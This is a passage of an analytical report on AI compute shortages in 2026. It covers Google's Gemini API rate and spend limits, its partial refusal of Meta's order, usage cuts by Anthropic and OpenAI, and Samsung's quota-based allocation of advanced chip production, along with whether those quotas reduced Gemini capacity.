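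In June 2026 Google added limits on how fast a project can spend money, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026). The amounts below apply to any ten-minute period. The last column converts the September limit into input tokens on Gemini 3.5 Flash, ignoring output.

| Tier | Payments needed to qualify | Limit in July | Limit in September | Tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
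| 1 | None, only a billing account | $10 | $10 | 0.7 million |
| 2 | $100 | $200 | $50 | 3.3 million |
| 3 | $1,000 | $200 | $200 | 13.3 million |

Google cut the middle tier's limit by three quarters between its July and September versions. Whether the limits apply depends on a customer's billing history. Google says they are meant to protect customers from unexpected charges, which is plausible because a faulty program or a stolen password can run up a huge bill overnight. But the limits also stop sudden bursts of traffic from reaching Google's machines.

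Developers can't easily plan around the other limits, because Google shows each project its own figures on a private dashboard and says even those are not guaranteed. In Pasaribu's thread *Clarification on Gemini API Requests Per Day (RPD) Limits* on Google's forum, a developer asked for the daily limits of the three paid tiers and was referred to that dashboard. Outsiders therefore have no public record of the limits over time and can't tell whether ordinary developers lost capacity when Meta did.

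Google publishes the order in which it drops requests. On 2 April 2026, weeks after turning down part of Meta's order, it introduced Flex and Priority service for developers who use the Gemini API (Loher and Harrirou, 2026, *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*). If standard traffic surges, Google can interrupt Flex requests to make room, but it doesn't interrupt Priority requests.

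Loher and Harrirou suggest Priority for live content moderation, one of Meta's uses of Gemini. But Priority's default rate limit is only 0.3 times the standard one, according to Google's *Priority inference*. A customer already using its full standard limit could therefore send at most 30% of its requests through Priority. Customers can ask for a higher limit, but Google doesn't guarantee one.

None of the accounts names the "several other" customers that Google restricted along with Meta, or gives how much Gemini access they were denied. Bloomberg describes restrictions on several clients. These don't seem to be the published rate limits, which apply to every developer. The customers were probably large buyers whose requests Google considered individually, as it presumably did with Meta's.

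### A gap growing every day

Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google AI Studio, wrote on 25 February 2026, shortly before the limit on Meta, that people greatly underestimated the shortage of computing power. He guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a "single digit %" every day, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*. He didn't say whether he meant Google or the whole industry.

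| Daily growth | Gap after 30 days | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 times | 2.4 times | 38 times |
| 5% | 4.3 times | 81 times | 54 million times |
| 9% | 13 times | 2,300 times | 46 trillion times |

The higher rates become implausible within months. If demand exceeded capacity by 5% at the start and the gap grew by 5% a day, it would reach four times the original capacity after 90 days. At 1% a day, it would reach nearly twice the original capacity after a year. That is barely plausible if supply also grows quickly, but another year would multiply the gap by 38 again. Long before then, many customers would have found another supplier, used a smaller model or given up. For comparison, Google reported in April that API traffic had risen 60% in a quarter, which is about 0.5% a day and would be 6.6-fold over a year.

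Kilpatrick's guess could still have been right for a few weeks. The gap between demand and capacity is small compared with either, so a slight rise in demand can widen it quickly. If Google can serve 100 requests and receives 105, a 1% rise in demand widens the gap by 21%. His guess is therefore useful as a sign that someone close to Gemini's developers saw the shortage getting worse in February, but not as a forecast.

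### Anthropic and OpenAI

Google's main competitors also cut back in 2026. Anthropic made allowances run out faster at peak hours from late March and stopped some outside tools, including OpenClaw, from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions, according to Scientific American. Several weeks earlier, Boris Cherny, who leads its coding tool Claude Code, had said that the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks.

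The peak-hour rule is good evidence of a shortage, because it encourages people to move their work to quieter times. If Anthropic had only wanted to reduce total use, it could have cut allowances equally at every hour. Google's May rules for the Gemini app don't mention the time of day. The block on outside tools probably had more to do with cost because, as Lennart Heim points out in the same article, a subscriber on a $20 plan often uses more computing than $20 buys.

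OpenAI's changes in the autumn look more like an attempt to sell a more expensive plan. The company halved the allowance for new subscribers to its $200 plan and launched a $500 plan with the highest limits, according to ynet's *יש לכם מנוי בסיסי או חינמי בג'מיני*.

### Shortage, cost or sales

Google's limits probably had different causes at different times. The November 2025 cut came within days of a popular release and affected several products at once, so a shortage explains it well. The May change looks more like cost control, since it tied each user's allowance to the computing they use, regardless of the hour. It would also have eased a shortage by discouraging the heaviest requests.

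The October change is the most likely to have been a sales push. If the May multiples still applied, AI Plus at $4.99 offered twice as much computing per dollar as AI Pro, which gave many people little reason to upgrade until Google removed the Pro models from AI Plus. If Google had only wanted to save computing, it could have let AI Plus subscribers spend their existing allowance on a few Pro prompts, though removing the models saves more because many people never use their whole allowance. TechRadar presumes Google wanted both the savings and the subscriptions.

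A sales push doesn't explain the reported December cut well, because Ultra subscribers have no bigger plan to buy, though they might buy extra credits.

Google has the figures that could settle this. If its machines were nearly full only at busy hours, a limit that stayed the same at all hours was probably meant to save money or sell upgrades. Subscription numbers would show how many people upgraded after 13 November, and internal forecasts would show whether Google had counted on those upgrades. Outsiders can watch whether limits loosen when Google adds capacity. The limits didn't loosen in October, when Google began receiving computing from SpaceX, but Gemini 4 Argon came out that month and may have used the extra capacity.

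The restrictions on businesses are stronger evidence of a shortage than Google's limits on its app users. Every prompt from a free user or a flat-fee subscriber costs Google money, so it could have limited them to control costs or sell more paid plans. Meta was trying to buy more, so a push towards paid plans can't explain why Google turned it down, and cost control could explain it only if Google was selling Gemini to Meta at a loss.

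## Samsung's quotas for advanced chip production

Samsung was short of factory lines to make advanced chips. In early July 2026, the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo reported that Samsung's foundry business was allocating part of its production by quota.

### What the newspaper reported

Samsung had put quotas on some processes and was concentrating its limited capacity on the more important customers and processes, according to a summary of the article by the Taiwanese news site udn. It gave existing customers priority and accepted new customers' orders selectively. Its 4-nanometre production was almost fully booked through 2027, and some of its 8-nanometre lines were nearly full.

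The newspaper's sources were unnamed industry figures. One, an executive at a chip design company, said the quotas had started "this year" and that Samsung was favouring projects with clear prospects. The executive gave no month, so the quotas could have started before or after Google turned down part of Meta's order.

The word "quota" may make the arrangement sound more formal than it is. 中财网's *4nm近售罄、部分8nm接近满载 三星晶圆代工开始选择性接单* (2026) gives the English term as "allocation". In the chip trade, a product is on allocation when the maker can't fill every order and decides how much each customer gets. Samsung hasn't made its criteria public. It might assign each customer a fixed number of wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) or let its sales staff decide case by case.

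The report is believable because signs of a shortage had appeared months earlier. On 16 January, a source at a firm that prepares designs for Samsung's factories told ZDNet Korea that 4- and 8-nanometre orders were backing up. Another industry source said Samsung was asking customers to tell it about extra 8-nanometre orders as early as possible.

### Why a foundry prefers a few large orders

Samsung's foundry had 121 customers at the end of 2025, according to Financial News' *Samsung Foundry Spreads Its Wings Again, Poised to Return to Profit* (2026). Serving them takes engineers as well as machines. For each new design, engineers adapt the layout to the process, order the masks that print the circuit, test samples and find the causes of defects. A small order needs nearly as much of this work as a large one.

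Suppose a foundry has 10,000 wafers a month to sell and each design needs 30 engineers. Four orders of 2,500 wafers would fill the line and occupy 120 engineers, while forty orders of 250 wafers would occupy 1,200 engineers for the same output. Large orders also help raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because engineers see the same defect many times and can find its cause sooner.

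Samsung seems to be short of engineers. In July it was considering outsourcing some design work on a chip for Google because demand for its 2-nanometre process had stretched its own staff, according to *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows* (Wang, 2026).

The disadvantage is dependence on a few customers. If one of the four large customers in the example cancelled, a quarter of the line would be empty. This risk is smaller when other customers are waiting to take its place.

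### What a quota means for a small designer

A small company often tests a new chip on a shared wafer, which carries prototypes from several companies and lets them split the cost. Samsung used to run shared 8-nanometre wafers at least once a quarter. ZDNet Korea reported that Samsung planned only two runs in 2026, one in the first quarter and one in the third, because production orders had left little room for prototypes.

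A startup that finished its design in April would therefore have had to wait until the third quarter. If its prototype came back four months later with a fault, the corrected version would have missed 2026. The startup would have been paying its engineers throughout without having a product to sell.

Even a working prototype doesn't guarantee production. A new customer that wants a few hundred wafers has neither a record with Samsung nor a large order, so both preferences the newspaper described work against it. Small companies that already have chips made at Samsung are better placed. ZDNet Korea names two Korean AI chip companies, Rebellions and HyperExcel, among Samsung's 4-nanometre customers.

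Samsung has offered some other customers its 5-nanometre process, according to *삼성 파운드리, 4나노 풀캐파에 5나노 주문 늘어…AI·서버로 영역 확대* (전, 2026). It has a proven yield and costs less than the 2- and 3-nanometre processes. But a company with a finished 4-nanometre design would have to redo much of the layout, and the chip would probably be larger or use more power.

### What filled the 4-nanometre lines

Samsung's own memory business took the largest share. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. Through HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, Samsung's memory division largely made the base dies itself. For HBM4, customers such as Nvidia and AMD wanted more speed and better power efficiency, so Samsung moved the work to its foundry's 4-nanometre process.

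In March, *Samsung Reportedly Allocates 50%+ of Pyeongtaek Foundry Capacity to HBM4 Base Die* (TrendForce, 2026), citing the Korean newspaper Hankyung, put the capacity of Samsung's foundry at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, at 30,000 wafers a month. Samsung planned to use over half for HBM4 base dies, which would leave under 15,000 for everything else. By August, base dies were taking an estimated 50–60% of Samsung's 4-nanometre capacity, according to *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang, 2026).

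The two estimates measure slightly different things, because Pyeongtaek also makes 5-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips. They are compatible if Samsung can make at least 25,000 wafers a month at 4 nanometres, since 60% of 25,000 is 15,000.

The share still looks high compared with the amount of memory Samsung expected to make. TrendForce puts Samsung's planned HBM4 output for 2026 at more than 5.5 billion gigabits. At 36 gigabytes a stack, a common size, that is about 19 million stacks, each with one base die. If a wafer yields 400 working base dies, Samsung would need about 48,000 wafers for the year, or 4,000 a month. Even if half the finished stacks failed and wasted their base dies, it would need only 8,000 wafers a month. Samsung may have been making base dies early for 2027, or losing far more of them than assumed here. The press estimates could also be too high.

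People in the industry agree that base dies took up much of the line's capacity. One of them told 전 that Samsung's memory division had become the foundry's largest customer.

Nvidia was another big customer. Samsung makes Nvidia's Groq 3, an inference chip, on the 4-nanometre line. (Some Korean articles spell the name "Grok", but the chip is unrelated to xAI's models.) Nvidia sells it in racks of 256 chips and announced in August that full production had begun, according to Choi (2026), in *Samsung Foundry, Home to NVIDIA’s ‘Grok 3’ Chip… Operating at Full Capacity*. 전 reports that orders were larger than expected. Qualcomm also had chips made on the line.

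Other customers came because TSMC had no spare capacity. In about March, The Korea Herald's *TSMC fully booked at 2nm through 2028, opening door for Samsung* reported that orders from Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Apple had filled TSMC's most advanced process for years. An industry estimate in IT之家's *台积电产能吃紧，消息称三星欲凭 2nm 工艺抢夺谷歌亚马逊服务器芯片订单* puts unmet demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 at about 600,000. That is about 50,000 a month, well above Pyeongtaek's reported capacity. However, a customer can't move a 3-nanometre design to Samsung's 4-nanometre line without redesigning it.

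Some of these customers had left Samsung for TSMC because of poor yields. According to 鍾's article for the Taiwanese site cnyes, which also summarises the Chosun report, they were now reconsidering Samsung both as a second supplier and to bargain with TSMC over prices. Others were small companies that TSMC no longer had room for.

### Full lines and spare capacity

While Samsung was rationing 4-nanometre production that summer, its foundry as a whole was using only 70–80% of its capacity, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Foundry Eyes 2H26 Full Utilization* (2026). Both can be true because the overall figure averages full lines with emptier ones. The proportions below are hypothetical.

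| Lines | Share of total capacity | Share of these lines in use | Contribution to overall utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-nanometre | 30% | 100% | 30 points |
| 8-nanometre | 20% | 95% | 19 points |
| All others | 50% | 55% | 27.5 points |
| Total | 100% | | 76.5% |

Samsung can't quickly move production from its full lines to its idle ones. The older lines lack the equipment to print 4-nanometre circuits, and converting a newer line takes months of installation and testing. Customers can sometimes switch to another process instead, which is why Samsung's salespeople were promoting the 5-nanometre process.

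Reports differ on how full Samsung's Pyeongtaek lines were. Reuters reported in August, in an article carried by The Standard, that the 4-nanometre line had been full since late 2025. But Li and Tsai, in *Samsung Foundry rebounds with utilization above 80% in 1Q26*, put Pyeongtaek's utilization in the 80% range for the first quarter, and TrendForce's March article put it above 90%. These lower figures also cover 5-nanometre and 7-nanometre production, so the 4-nanometre line could have been full while the others had spare capacity.

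TrendForce also reported in August that utilisation at 4 and 5 nanometres had fallen below 50% in 2025. The line could still have filled late in the year, and the backlog of orders in January suggests that it filled quickly. These are all press estimates, and some of the differences between them may be errors.

Hankyung also reported in March that outside orders alone had not filled Samsung's capacity. Outside customers were therefore short of 4-nanometre wafers largely because Samsung's memory division was taking so many.

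### Prices and quotas

Samsung raised its prices for new orders in July, the month the newspaper reported the quotas. Reuters got the details from two unnamed people, and Samsung declined to comment.

| Process | Customers | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4-nanometre (SF4) | China and the United States | 10–15% |
| 4-nanometre (SF4) | Taiwan | 5–10% |
| 5-nanometre (SF5) | No breakdown by region | 10–15% |
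| 8-nanometre | No breakdown by region | Nearly 10% |

The smaller rise in Taiwan may reflect competition from TSMC, which is based there. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung raises advanced foundry prices by up to 15%* reports that TSMC had told customers to expect increases of 5–10% on its most advanced processes from January. Samsung could therefore charge more without losing its price advantage.

A year earlier, Samsung had more reason to cut prices than to raise them. Suppose a line that can make 10,000 wafers a month costs $100 million a month to own and staff, plus $2,000 in materials per wafer. If the line is half empty, an extra order at $8,000 a wafer adds $6,000 per wafer to Samsung's earnings, because Samsung pays the $100 million anyway. If the line is full, the same order displaces wafers that another customer would have bought for, say, $15,000 each, and Samsung loses $7,000 per wafer.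 *퀄컴과 길어진 협상…HBM4가 바꾼 삼성전자 파운드리 셈법* (박, 2026) describes how Samsung stopped needing cheap orders to keep its lines busy.

Higher prices reduce the number of orders, and a quota divides capacity among the remaining orders. If a line can make 100 wafers and customers want 150, a 12% price rise might reduce orders to 135. Samsung would still have to refuse 35 wafers. It could keep raising the price until orders matched capacity, but it had good reason to stop earlier because customers choose a foundry years before they need the chips, and one that feels exploited in 2026 may take its next design elsewhere. Samsung had half-empty lines as recently as 2025 and will want those customers again if demand falls.

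Chinese customers were among those accepting the steepest price increases, but Samsung couldn't fill all their orders because it had to supply American customers and reserve capacity for its own chips. If Samsung had allocated wafers by price alone, Chinese companies would probably have received more.

Price is even less useful for deciding how many wafers the memory division should get. Samsung makes its profit on a base die when it sells the finished memory stack, and memory was earning far more than the foundry. In the second quarter, memory produced 99.7% of Samsung's operating profit, while its other chip businesses, including the foundry, lost an estimated 600 billion won. An outside customer would have to pay enough for a wafer to make up for the profit on all the memory Samsung could have sold with it.

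### From September to December

The shortage continued through the autumn. On 29 October Kang Seok-chae, a vice-president of the foundry business, told investors that demand for processes at 8 nanometres and below would greatly exceed capacity in 2027 (이, *삼성 파운드리 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘는다"…2나노 수주 2배*). He expected utilisation of more than 100%. Foundries usually measure utilisation against a planned output that allows for maintenance, so a line can slightly exceed 100% if it runs better than planned.

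This forecast is better evidence of a shortage than the summer's anonymous reports, because it came from a named executive speaking to investors. He didn't mention quotas in the reported remarks, but a foundry that expects far more orders than it can fill has to choose between customers somehow. No one seems to have reported that Samsung has ended the quotas.

Samsung was adding capacity at 8, 4 and 2 nanometres but had not said how much or when. Its new factories in Taylor, Texas, will do little to help companies waiting for 4-nanometre wafers. The first is due to start operating in 2027, and orders from Tesla, Broadcom and Arm had reportedly filled its 2-nanometre lines by September, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Taylor Fab Reportedly Fully Booked for 2nm by Tesla, Broadcom, Arm* (2026). The second will make 2-nanometre base dies for memory going to AMD and Nvidia. Customers have already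 ordered its whole output, but mass production won't begin until 2030, according to The News International's *Samsung targets second Texas plant to produce HBM base dies*.

Samsung was also bargaining harder. In September, about nine months after Qualcomm's chief executive had confirmed talks over 2-nanometre chips, the two companies were still negotiating and disagreed about price. An industry source told 박 that Samsung had enough orders, including base dies, that it did not need to accept unreasonable terms.

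Samsung expected AI and other high-performance chips to provide more than 30% of its foundry revenue in 2026, up from 15–20% in late 2025. *삼성 파운드리, 스마트폰에서 AI로 중심 이동…내년 HPC 매출 50% 돌파* (이, 2026) reports that their share is on course to pass half in 2027. Samsung said in October that foundry results had improved sharply, but it doesn't publish the division's profit.

Although Samsung's production lines are full, its share of global foundry revenue fell to 5.9% in the second quarter, while TSMC's rose to 72.5%, according to TrendForce figures cited in *Why TSMC's capacity crunch opens the door for Samsung's foundry* (Moon, 2026). Samsung's foundry revenue grew, but its rivals' grew faster.

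### Whether the quotas reduced Gemini capacity

The evidence suggests that TSMC made the processors in the TPUs that ran Gemini in March 2026. In June, The Information reported on Google's plans for a future TPU codenamed Icefish. According to TechNews' *消息指台積電持續生產 Google TPU 邏輯核心，三星 2 奈米則代工元件* (2026), TSMC would "continue" to make the main computing part, which implies that it was already making it.

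Samsung may make a part for Icefish that connects the chip to its memory, using the 2-nanometre process. In July, Samsung was considering outside help with the design of this part. Because the part was still being designed then, Google's data centres can't have been short of it in March.

In August, one of Reuters' sources said Google was also talking to Samsung about the 4-nanometre process. The source didn't name the chips, and Google didn't respond to Reuters. If the talks were about TPUs, they were about future ones. The Chosun report mentioned that Samsung was expanding its work with Google, which could easily be misread to mean that Samsung was already rationing Google's AI chips.

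#### The memory route

Samsung could also have affected Gemini through its memory chips. Every TPU uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of which is made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Google hasn't published how it divides its orders among them, but some of the TPUs running Gemini in March may well have used Samsung's memory.

That memory would not have needed the rationed 4-nanometre line. Ironwood, the newest TPU Google was offering customers at the start of 2026, uses HBM3E, and Samsung's memory division largely made the base dies for that generation. The foundry makes base dies for HBM4, which Samsung began to ship commercially only in February. Even a chip designed for HBM4 would have had to be packaged, tested and installed before it could process requests.

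The quotas should also have increased, not reduced, the supply of memory for AI chips, because Samsung was giving more than half of the line to base dies at the expense of outside customers. Companies with their own 4-nanometre designs had much more reason to complain.

The argument is slightly stronger for Samsung's memory factories. At some point, Samsung moved half of its HBM production to HBM4 and stopped making one version of HBM3E, according to Newsquawk's *Samsung Electronics (005930 KS) has allocated half of its HBM production capacity*. This could have left less memory for existing TPUs, but the decision was separate from the foundry quotas, and Newsquawk doesn't mention any effect on Google.

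#### What would have to be true

For the quotas to have reduced Gemini capacity by March 2026, all of the following would have to be true:

- Google's machines needed a part made on one of the rationed processes.
- Samsung delivered too few of those parts, early enough to delay machines due by March.
- Google or its suppliers couldn't get a substitute.
- That part limited the number of machines Google could run, rather than processors, memory, electricity or anything else.

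The first condition could be met, because a server contains many minor chips and can't run without some of them. Samsung, for example, uses its 8-nanometre process to make a chip that connects Intel's processors to other parts of a computer. It isn't clear whether Google's TPU servers use this chip. Intel, as an existing customer, would also have had priority under the quotas.

The second condition is very hard to meet. An advanced wafer typically spends about three months in the factory, and packaging, testing and installation add more time. A shortage that delayed machines in March would probably have had to start in autumn 2025, but the design executive said the quotas began in 2026. There is no evidence for the third or fourth condition. Samsung's quotas therefore almost certainly did not cause the limit on Meta.

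Samsung's quotas could affect Google later. If Samsung makes the memory connection for Icefish, a delay to that part could hold up the whole chip, even if TSMC delivers every processor on time. Samsung may also make Axion 3, a general-purpose server processor that Google expects to use from late 2027, though IT之家 reports that TSMC would probably make the first batches. On 2 December, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) still described Google as considering Samsung. As a new customer for these chips, Google would not have an existing customer's priority, but its orders would be large, and Samsung would have good reason to accept them.

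Meta may come to depend on Samsung more directly. In July 中财网 reported that Meta planned to have Samsung make hundreds of thousands of its MTIA AI chips on a 2-nanometre process, in a project worth more than 10 trillion won (roughly $7 billion). If the project goes ahead, a shortage at Samsung could limit the computing power Meta has for its own models.
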